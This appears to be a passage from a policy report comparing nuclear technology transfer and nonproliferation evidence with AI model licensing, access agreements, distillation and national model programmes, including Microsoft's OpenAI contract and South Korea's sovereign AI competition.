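Nuclear suppliers became stricter after India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, links the explosion to the American-led creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules, and to a 1978 US law that set tougher conditions for nuclear cooperation. Gibbons (2020), also cited by Stafford and Trager, found that after 1974 most major suppliers required countries to join nonproliferation agreements before helping them,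 and that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join the treaty. The technology therefore seems to have been a better inducement once suppliers were willing to withhold it.

It is harder to say how many countries the treaty kept from building nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about 40 countries could build them, while only nine have. But some of the others may never have wanted a bomb, and several had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. A review of historical research by H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a scholarly forum, likewise concludes that the story "was not so simple" as the popular account, in which the treaty alone kept the number of nuclear states in single digits.

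### Studies of nuclear assistance

India's bomb is the standard example of civilian nuclear aid contributing to a weapons programme. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States added 21 tons of heavy water for it the following year. The reactor's design was ideal for producing weapons-grade plutonium, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion.

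*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) argued that India was part of a pattern. It analysed more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) reports that Brown and Kaplow (2014) found a similar link for IAEA technical aid related to the fuel cycle, which involves producing reactor fuel and treating it after use.

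Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower category, which he calls sensitive assistance. This covers help designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Research and power reactors don't count. By this definition, 12 countries received sensitive assistance between 1958 and 1997.

Kroenig used data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate how such help changed a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year. After he controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and several other factors, sensitive assistance raised the chance by 711%, or roughly eightfold. For example, a 0.1% chance would become about 0.8%.

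The effect is so large partly because suppliers can pass on skills that are hard to write down. From 1981 to 1991, Iraq tried one enrichment method after another, with many failures. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. American chemical firms had no such help in using their German patents.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because it depends on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's findings held when he left out each of the three in turn. North Korea, another recipient, tested a bomb in 2006, but the remaining eight recipients have not acquired one. Whether a country counts as a recipient can also be debatable. Kroenig describes Egypt as a country that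 suppliers repeatedly turned away, yet he lists it as a recipient because of French help with reprocessing in 1980.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Fuhrmann and Kroenig both find that foreign help leads to weapons, but they disagree about which kinds of help do. If the danger comes mainly from enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and bomb designs, suppliers can share reactors fairly safely. If it also comes from training and ordinary reactors, as Fuhrmann puts it, "proliferation-proof" assistance doesn't exist.

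### Who asks for help and who gets it

A government that has already decided to build a bomb has good reason to seek civilian nuclear help, which can provide trained staff and a cover story. Comparing countries that receive help with those that don't can therefore mislead, as can comparing companies that download open weights with those that don't. Suppliers' choices can also skew the comparison. In another study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that countries give civilian help to their allies, to the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to other democracies. An enemy's enemy is likely to face a threat and so to want a bomb anyway, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is. An ally may already have protection and so less reason to want a bomb, which would make the help look safer than it is.

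Kroenig tried to correct for such differences by matching. Recipients of sensitive assistance had a substantial industrial base in 75% of the years after they first received it, and a long-standing rival in 76%. For other countries, the figures were 23% and 27%. Kroenig paired each observation of a recipient with the most similar observation of a country that had received no help, which made the two groups nearly equal on both measures. In the matched data, sensitive assistance raised the chance of acquiring a bomb by more than 1,200%.

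But two countries with similar industries and rivals may still differ in how much their governments want a bomb. Kroenig partly addressed this problem by restricting the analysis to 18 countries with nuclear weapons programmes, which cut the estimated increase by more than half, to 338%. Sensitive assistance therefore appears to help countries that already want a bomb, although suppliers may have favoured the countries most likely to succeed.

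The order of events also matters. Miller found ten countries that sought nuclear weapons while they had a nuclear energy programme, meaning a power reactor in operation or under construction. Five of them (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan) started their weapons programmes before they began work on the reactors. The reactor came first in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan, but Iran had suspended construction by the time it began to seek weapons. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it sought weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever meant to build a bomb. Another 28 countries had energy programmes at some time between 1945 and 2009 but never seriously tried to get nuclear weapons.

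The next table shows the yearly chance that a country began to seek nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000. A country-year is one country observed for one year. The numbers of programmes are calculated from Miller's percentages.

| Status of power reactors | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
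| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with energy programmes look less likely to seek nuclear weapons if only operating reactors count, and more than twice as likely if reactors under construction count too. The second result rests on four weapons programmes, including the doubtful Iranian case. Richer and more industrialised countries are more likely to build both reactors and bombs. When Miller controlled for this, countries with an energy programme had 40% higher odds of seeking a weapon, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Seven of his nine main estimates pointed to lower odds, and none was clearly different from zero.

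Miller's results count against energy programmes having a large effect, but with so few cases he can't rule out a moderate one in either direction, as he partly acknowledges. Energy programmes again made little difference among countries that sought weapons. Four of the nine countries with an energy programme acquired them, compared with three of the eight without. These figures are sensitive to how a single country is classified. If North Korea were counted as having an energy programme, they would be five of ten and two of seven.

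Miller and Fuhrmann measured different things, so their findings don't directly contradict each other. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller also leaves out research reactors, including the one that produced India's plutonium. Research reactors and training may give a country useful knowledge early on, while a full energy programme may later give it something to lose.

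Miller argues that political effects offset the technical help that energy programmes give to building a bomb. Reactors, foreign contracts and inspections give intelligence agencies more to watch, and a country that relies on nuclear electricity would suffer more from sanctions on fuel and equipment. Both effects exist largely because governments feared that reactors would help more countries build bombs and took precautions. His results are therefore a guide only to sharing with those precautions in place.

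### Britain with and without American help

Britain received American nuclear help, lost it and then regained it, so its history comes as close as one country's can to showing how a weapons programme develops with and without help. In 1943 it merged most of its bomb project into the American one. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and at other American sites.

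The US Atomic Energy Act, passed in August 1946, effectively banned the release of sensitive data on industrial uses of atomic energy and on the design and manufacture of weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The law made no exception for Britain. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led the design work. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

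British ministers had approved a reactor to produce plutonium in December 1945, months before the American law, so the refusal did not start the British programme. They also wanted a bomb for Britain's standing in the world. The cut-off probably made the programme larger and more urgent, because Britain had to reproduce work that it might otherwise have obtained from the United States. The wartime sharing still helped the programme after access ended, because Penney and his colleagues retained what they had learned.

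In 1958 the United States changed its law so that it could share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain qualified because of its own programme, and the two governments signed an agreement that July. Similarly, in Gans and Stern's analysis of licensing, a firm that can build a technology itself gets better terms from a supplier.

American help then began to replace British work. Britain adopted a modified American design for its hydrogen bombs, and from 1962 it tested its warheads in Nevada. In 1960 it cancelled Blue Streak, its own long-range ballistic missile, and planned to buy Skybolt, an American bomber-launched missile. The American offer was one reason for the cancellation, but Blue Streak was also expensive and would have been vulnerable to a surprise attack.

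The United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962, leaving Britain with neither missile. Britain didn't restart Blue Streak. In December, President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain submarine-launched Polaris missiles, which it later replaced with Trident, another American missile. Britain therefore responded to the withdrawal by finding a better arrangement with the same supplier. It might have acted differently if Kennedy had offered nothing.

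Britain has never built another long-range ballistic missile of its own, but it can still design and produce warheads, it builds the submarines, and its prime minister decides whether to fire. Britain clearly has a nuclear weapons programme by the first measure of independent development, but it is much less independent if the measure is how much of the system it develops from scratch. The same is true of Cursor with Composer 2.

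Kroenig's list of recipients doesn't include Britain, which already had the bomb before the 1958 agreement. Studies of who acquires nuclear weapons generally stop following a country once it has them, so they can't detect a substitution effect like this one, in which a country keeps its weapons but stops developing an important part of them.

### Transfer, inspection and protection

Nuclear suppliers have used different combinations of technology transfers, inspections of how recipients use the technology, and military protection. Each can affect whether a recipient builds a bomb.

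The type of technology determines how much the recipient still depends on the supplier. In 1958 Israel had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built Israel a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant, and gave it a weapon design. Israel had assembled its first nuclear weapon by 1967. A power reactor of the most common type leaves its owner far more dependent, because it needs a steady supply of enriched fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for such reactors. A country can escape this dependence by building an enrichment plant, which would also bring it closer to a bomb. In the 1970s the United States tried to stop exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or to impose stricter inspections. It succeeded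 at least partly in every case.

Inspections make it harder to divert material from a declared plant, but they are less effective against a plant that nobody knows exists. India's Canadian reactor was not subject to IAEA inspections. From 1978 the United States exported nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992. Neither rule could stop a government willing to build in secret. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992, by which time it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

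Analysts who expect a country to use its civilian technology for a bomb can also miss a hidden programme. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq's chances of building a bomb by the 1990s depended heavily on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor soon. Iraq instead worked on enrichment, largely unnoticed, and was probably a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort.

A security guarantee can substitute for having nuclear weapons. An ally promises to defend the protected country, with nuclear weapons if necessary, but keeps control of them. Like access to an AI model, the guarantee can be withdrawn. In Kroenig's main analysis, a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state reduced the chance of acquiring the bomb by about 83%, although the evidence is weak (significant only at the 10% level). Among countries that had weapons programmes, the estimated effect was smaller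 and not statistically significant. Guarantees may therefore be better at discouraging a country from starting a programme than at persuading it to stop one.

Doubts about a guarantee can have the opposite effect. France belonged to NATO, but its leaders doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend French ones, and France tested a bomb in 1960. South Korea sought nuclear weapons in the 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn some of its troops. It gave up under American pressure, which worked partly because South Korea relied on the United States for its defence and its nuclear industry. Cleary observes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* that the United States may have to take risks itself if it wants others to believe that an entire relationship is at stake.

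The three conditions often occur together, so it's hard to tell which one restrains a country. Japan received French help with reprocessing in 1971 and is on Kroenig's list, yet it has not built a bomb. It accepts inspections, has an American security guarantee and depends on a global nuclear industry. Many Japanese voters also strongly oppose nuclear weapons. A government that copied only the technology sharing could get a very different result.

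### Limits of the comparison with AI

Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. A country can produce nuclear electricity without owning an enrichment or reprocessing plant, so suppliers can sell reactors and withhold the technology closest to a bomb. But an AI model that finds security flaws in a hospital's software so the hospital can fix them may be just as good at finding flaws in an enemy's power grid. A supplier that keeps the model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, but a recipient that holds the weights can retrain the model to comply.

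This also means that restraint requires giving up more. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses nothing it could sell, and it can still have nuclear electricity. A country that promised not to develop the most capable AI systems might be giving up the systems most valuable to its companies and hospitals. That would make it harder to keep out of the race, as in Stafford and Trager's model.

Inspection would be harder for AI too. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, seal containers and look for missing material. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact, so nothing is missing. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity, which would help inspectors find where a country could train a frontier model. But the same computers can serve ordinary customers one week and train a military model the next, and an inspector could not tell which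 from outside the building.

Suppliers of AI may have less influence over recipients than suppliers of reactor fuel do. An AI supplier can cut off API access at any time, somewhat as a fuel supplier can stop deliveries, but it cannot cut off a recipient that has already downloaded the model's weights. Eleven of the 12 countries that made fuel rods belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the group's rules were difficult to avoid. In AI, a single developer that publishes a good enough model can undermine an agreement among all the others.

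Governments had also seen what nuclear weapons could do before they negotiated the treaty, and they knew what they were promising not to build. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the breakthrough in their model hasn't happened yet, but consider the strategic problem fundamentally similar. In practice, a promise about a system that nobody has built is harder to define, and therefore harder to check. Nuclear suppliers also had decades to correct their mistakes, whereas AI developers replace their best models within months. The suppliers adopted full inspections as a common condition of supply in 1992, 24 years after the UN approved the treaty and 18 years after India's explosion.

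## Licence and access agreements between AI companies

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft resembled deals in which nuclear suppliers offered governments technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its products, and it agreed not to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. In October 2025 the two companies lifted that restriction, while Microsoft kept its access. Comparing Microsoft's own models from before and after that date comes closest to testing how such a restriction affects independent development. Outsiders know the old terms mainly from interviews and press reports, and the new ones from the companies' summaries.

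### Microsoft under the restriction

The ban was to last until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI unit, told them the cap was a big limitation for a company of Microsoft's size.

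Microsoft could still develop its own models. According to The Information, it was working on MAI-1 in 2024, a model with roughly 500 billion parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than a trillion. In August 2025 it began public testing of MAI-1-preview. Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* describes this as the division's first end-to-end trained foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses). Training used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with more than 100,000 for xAI's Grok, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*.

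The model was well behind the frontier. About two months later it ranked 36th on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed this out to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who replied that it was a very small model, meant to prove that the team had the core skills.

The contract may not be the reason Microsoft stayed small. In April 2025, with the restriction still in force, Suleyman argued in NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* (2025) for following three to six months behind the leaders, because it was cheaper and avoided duplicate work. He may have preferred not to mention an awkward clause. But Nadella made the same argument to Patel after the restriction had gone, saying that because Microsoft had OpenAI's models, he did not want to spend computing power on duplicating them. This is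 the substitution effect, which can occur without a contractual ban.

### The new terms and what followed

Microsoft (2025) announced that its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI allows it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, a limit on computing power still applies, but the limit is far above what developers were using to train leading models at the time.

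The agreement also made Microsoft's access more secure. OpenAI could previously have ended Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had achieved AGI, as HotHardware explains. Now an independent panel has to verify such a declaration, and Microsoft's rights to models and products continue through 2032 even if it does. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end earlier, in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft keeps its rights to weights, model designs and the code for running and fine-tuning models, which don't count as research methods. It therefore has most of what it needs to run and modify OpenAI's models, but several years before the licence ends it could lose access to the methods OpenAI uses to make new ones.

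Lifting the ban let Microsoft build more, and its plans became much more ambitious, even though safer access gave it less reason to build. In the first section's example, reducing the chance of losing access from 50% to 20% would lower the gain from building from 55 to 40.

| Date | Terms | Microsoft's own development |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | No AGI development; cap on model size | Plans to stay three to six months behind |
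| August 2025 | Same | MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 chips |
| October–November 2025 | Ban lifted; rights extended through 2032 | Superintelligence team announced nine days later |
| April 2026 | Licence no longer exclusive | Aims for state-of-the-art models by 2027 |
| June 2026 | Same | Seven models, including its first reasoning model |
| November 2026 | Same | Seven more models |

A year after praising the advantages of coming second, Suleyman said that Microsoft "must deliver the absolute frontier", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026).

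The models improved too, though the evidence comes mostly from Microsoft. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) reported that people preferred Microsoft's reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the company's own blind comparisons. Five months later, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claimed that MAI Code 2 reached 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

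In July 2026, Microsoft was using its own models for some features in its products, but models rented from OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of the traffic in Copilot, its AI assistant (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*).

### Other reasons for Microsoft to build

The programme was growing before the ban ended. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn in November 2025 that Microsoft had been working towards self-sufficiency for about a year. Microsoft had also been negotiating with OpenAI for months and may have hired people because it expected better terms, which would make the periods before and after the ban ended look more alike.

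It is unclear whether the cap on computing power ever held Microsoft back, because neither company has published the figure. If MAI-1-preview was far below the cap, Microsoft could have trained something larger under the old contract. Even MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized model with about 35 billion parameters active at a time, might have been allowed. The ban could still have mattered indirectly. Researchers who want to work at the frontier are unlikely to join a company that has promised to stay away from it, and a company has little reason to buy chips for a team that isn't allowed to use them.

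Microsoft had meanwhile added OpenAI to its official list of competitors in July 2024. Six months later, OpenAI announced a huge data centre project with Oracle, a rival cloud provider. The April 2026 amendment then ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, so OpenAI could sell its models and other products through any cloud, including Amazon's.

Microsoft had several commercial reasons to develop its own models that were unrelated to the contract. Stan reports that Microsoft switches a feature to its own model where this is cheaper or helps keep customers' data in a particular region. Microsoft also designs its own AI chips, and Nadella argued in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that there is little point in designing chips without a model to design them for. In the same interview, he agreed that Microsoft can offer deep customisation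 only with its own models. A strong in-house model also improves Microsoft's position in any future negotiation with OpenAI.

Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft had five years of access to OpenAI's technology left. The 2032 end date may push Microsoft to develop its own models, much as European regulators hoped that a fixed end to cheap line rental would push telephone companies to build networks. Depending on OpenAI had been risky from the beginning. California Insider reports that when a lawyer in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI asked about Microsoft's target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, Nadella answered that the return could have been zero, and that outsourcing had been a research risk as well as a financial one.

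The ban probably explains part of the change, but how much is unknown. The case is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a rich company can have nearly complete access to a leading developer's models and still expand its own programme. Access seems to have affected which models Microsoft built more than whether it built any. Its models mostly compete on price or on specific tasks, and it relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for much of the rest.

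### Amazon and Anthropic

Amazon is a rough comparison because it had a close partnership with a leading developer but no publicly known ban. It agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. In return, it received a minority stake and a large customer for its cloud and AI chips, and it could sell Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, its service for renting models.

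Amazon continued to develop its own models throughout. It introduced the Titan family in 2023 and launched a stronger one, Nova, in December 2024, within weeks of the second investment. It advertised Nova as at least 75% cheaper than the best models of similar ability on Bedrock. Its new version of Alexa, announced in 2025, uses both Nova and Claude.

Like Microsoft, Amazon developed cheaper models of its own and used its partner's models for other work. Amazon did this without a known contractual ban, so Microsoft's caution before October 2025 may have come more from its access to OpenAI's models than from the contract. But the comparison is loose. Amazon earns money from Bedrock whichever model a customer chooses, so it had less need for a leading model than a company whose main products depended on one. Amazon's announcements also mention nothing like Microsoft's broad licence to OpenAI's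 intellectual property, so Amazon may have had to work out more for itself.

### Apple and Google

Apple, by contrast, had already trained its own Apple Foundation Models, including one small enough to run on a phone, when it turned to another company's technology. In January 2026 Apple and Google jointly announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of these models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The new models would support Apple's AI features, including a more personal version of its assistant, Siri. These features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private cloud system.

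How much independence Apple gives up depends on whether it may use Gemini to train its own models. The joint statement doesn't settle this, since "based on" could mean anything from a lightly adapted Gemini to new models trained with its help. Press reports in March 2026 described a right to distil Gemini into smaller models for Apple's devices, but neither company has published the contract. If the reports are right, Google has sold Apple permission to do something AI companies usually forbid, and Apple could end up with models it can run without Google.

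Apple still works on models for its devices, and it designs the chips they run on and the system that protects users' data. By the three measures from the first section, it is in a similar position to Cursor with Composer 2. It has a programme and presumably spends a good deal on it, but another company supplies the underlying model.

This looks like the substitution effect, but the agreement may be a result of Apple's weak programme as much as a cause of it. In March 2025, before the agreement, Apple postponed the improved Siri it had promised the year before. Press reports put the fee at about $1 billion a year, which, if correct, is far less than it would cost Apple to compete at the frontier.

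### What the Federal Trade Commission found

Companies rarely publish their contracts, but a regulator can demand them. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to provide information.

The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and some rights to a share of revenue. To varying degrees, they also had rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions, or to be an exclusive supplier or seller. The AI developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, so some of the money returned to the investor. The partners also shared computing power, models, staff and confidential information.

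Each side therefore received something that could help it develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic got computing power, and could hardly have trained frontier models without it. The cloud companies got models to sell, and technical and business information that other companies couldn't obtain. Knowing how a leading developer trains its models and which chips suit them would make it cheaper to develop a competing model, even if the contract gave no right to copy anything.

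The staff identified three possible harms to competition. The partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and engineers, make it harder for the AI developers to change cloud providers, and give the cloud companies an advantage from their partners' sensitive information. A study of recipients alone would miss the first harm, which would reduce independent development by companies outside the partnerships.

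These are warnings about what could happen, and the staff did not estimate what any company would have built without its partnership. Some of the terms have also changed since the report, when Microsoft still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and had not yet regained the freedom to pursue AGI.

### What suppliers gain and give up

OpenAI released Microsoft, its largest partner, from a promise not to compete, apparently because it valued its own freedom and money for computing power more than it feared competition from Microsoft. In return, Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit public benefit corporation and gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's purchases of computing power. OpenAI could also develop some products with other companies and release open-weight models that met certain criteria. It agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud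 services.

Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI also discourages it from competing too hard with OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If a customer moves $100 of spending from OpenAI to one of Microsoft's models, Microsoft gains a $100 sale but loses $20 of shared revenue. If OpenAI would have made a $30 profit on that spending after paying Microsoft's share, Microsoft also loses about $8 through its stake.

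The April 2026 amendment will eventually weaken this restraint. Microsoft announced that the payments would be capped in total and would stop in 2030. HotHardware gives the cap as $38 billion, which corresponds to $190 billion of OpenAI revenue. Once OpenAI reaches the cap, it would keep the full $50 of profit in the example, and Microsoft would lose only about $14 by taking the customer. However, the amendment also ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI of a share of its own revenue, which makes using OpenAI's models cheaper for Microsoft compared with building its own.

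Other suppliers have different interests. Google's agreement with Apple earns Google a fee and makes it less urgent for Apple to develop a competing frontier model, much as in Gallini's analysis of licences that discourage a rival's research. Anthropic gets computing power and customers from Amazon, and a similar partnership with Google gives it some protection against a partner that builds its own models.

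### Bans on competing models

Few customers can negotiate a contract like Microsoft's. Most accept standard terms. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers build products with the answers they get, but forbid them to use the service to develop competing models, including by training a model on those answers.

Such a ban removes much of the enabling effect of access and leaves the substitution effect in place. The ban exists because distillation turns access into a form of transfer. It usually works like this:

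1. The customer writes or generates a large number of prompts in the areas where its own model is weak, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and collects the answers, with the reasoning steps if the supplier reveals them.
3. It removes poor answers, for instance by running the code to see if it works.
4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining answers.

A company that holds the weights can learn more from each prompt. At every step a language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Suppose the stronger model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An API customer typically sees only the token that the model picked, while someone with the weights can see all three numbers. The weaker model can then write an answer itself and learn from how far its own probabilities *q* are from the stronger model's *p*. A common measure of the gap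 is

Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*).

If the weaker model starts at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the gap is about 0.33, and it falls to about 0.05 once training has moved the model to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

Microsoft has given two accounts of whether it distils other labs' models. Suleyman writes that it doesn't, and told Semafor that he refuses to allow it. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* gives the reason that an imitator is tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. But Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft avoids distillation while developing its models, then gets some performance gains "at the very end" from a form of distillation that uses OpenAI's intellectual property. He may have meant separate versions for Microsoft's own products. If he meant the main MAI models, they are less independent than the phrase "trained from scratch" suggests.

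### Accusations of distillation

In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a memo to a US House of Representatives committee the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to distil its models.

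The numbers come from Anthropic, which did not publish the account records that would let others check them. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these developers and has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

If the figures are accurate, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, which makes a ban hard to enforce. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens. That is a lot for post-training, but developers use trillions of tokens for pretraining. A company that distilled on this scale would still have to pretrain its own model or start from someone else's weights.

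Abilities gained this way can spread to other companies. Cursor and Harvey adapted Moonshot's Kimi models for their own use. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Cursor and Harvey through Kimi, without any agreement with Anthropic covering that transfer.

Companies outside China distil too. The Next Web reports that when a lawyer asked Musk in court whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train Grok, he called it a general industry practice and, when pressed, answered "Partly". A supplier that catches a customer distilling its models can close the customer's accounts or sue, but neither removes what the customer's model has already learned. Contractual protections like those in OpenAI's agreement with SpaceX are easier to enforce against a large American company than against thousands of false accounts.

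### Competition law and promises not to build

An agreement between rivals not to develop something can be illegal, even if its purpose is safety. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements, including those between competitors to fix prices or divide markets. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms.

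Section 1 applies to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to stop training a model doesn't violate it. If two leading developers agree to stop together, a court could treat this as a restriction of output, a classic offence. Felstead applies the distinction to OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision. But the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance, and that could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors.

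Courts are generally more tolerant of a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a wider, legitimate deal. Microsoft's promise not to pursue AGI came with an investment, a supply of computing power and a licence, and OpenAI could have argued that it would not share its technology so freely with a company planning to replace it. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic with no wider deal attached would lack that justification. A standard ban on training competing models differs from both promises because it restricts only what customers do with the supplier's service, leaving them free to build competing models in other ways.

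The European Union exempts many technology licences from its ban on anti-competitive agreements. Under the rules that applied from 2014 to April 2026, a licence between competitors lost this exemption if it limited either side's own research and development, unless the limit was indispensable for keeping the licensed know-how from third parties. A licence that gave an AI company access to a competitor's technology in return for a promise not to develop its own would therefore have needed a separate justification.

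American antitrust law gives joint research projects some protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Two developers could therefore defend a shared research project more easily than a joint pause in development, although either arrangement could reduce the number of independently built models.

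Uncertainty may deter companies even from agreements that a court would allow. In December 2024, the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including the "safety zones" for arrangements they were unlikely to challenge. Companies can still ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared that going further would attract regulators' attention.

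## Government model programmes where others' models are available

South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland have all paid for language models of their own while better ones were for sale or free to download. The availability of those models seems to have had less influence on whether each country had a programme than on how much of the training it did itself. That ranges from the whole model in Switzerland to only the final stage in one of Singapore's latest releases.

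### South Korea's competition

The South Korean government announced a competition for a national AI model in June 2025. Fifteen groups of companies applied, and in August the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), a newsletter analysis written partly for investors, puts the total public budget at about $350 million. The ministry paid for computing power, data and recruitment from abroad. It planned to eliminate a team about every six months and give the remaining teams more support, until two were left.

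South Korea's national AI model project aimed to reduce reliance on foreign systems and reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the ministry's guidance required a Korean team to do everything from design to pretraining, and excluded any model made by fine-tuning an overseas one. The ministry in effect made the strictest measure of independent development a condition of funding, one that Cursor's Composer 2 would not have met.

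The rule left open how much a team could borrow for the rest of the system. In early January 2026, outsiders accused three of the five teams of relying on Chinese models:

- The head of an AI startup claimed that Upstage's model derived from one by Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Upstage answered that it had reused only open-source code for running the model, as Digital Today reports.
- SK Telecom's model resembled one of DeepSeek's. The company said that this, too, concerned code for running the model and had nothing to do with how it was trained.
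- Naver had taken encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. An encoder is a separate network that turns pictures or sound into numbers a language model can process.

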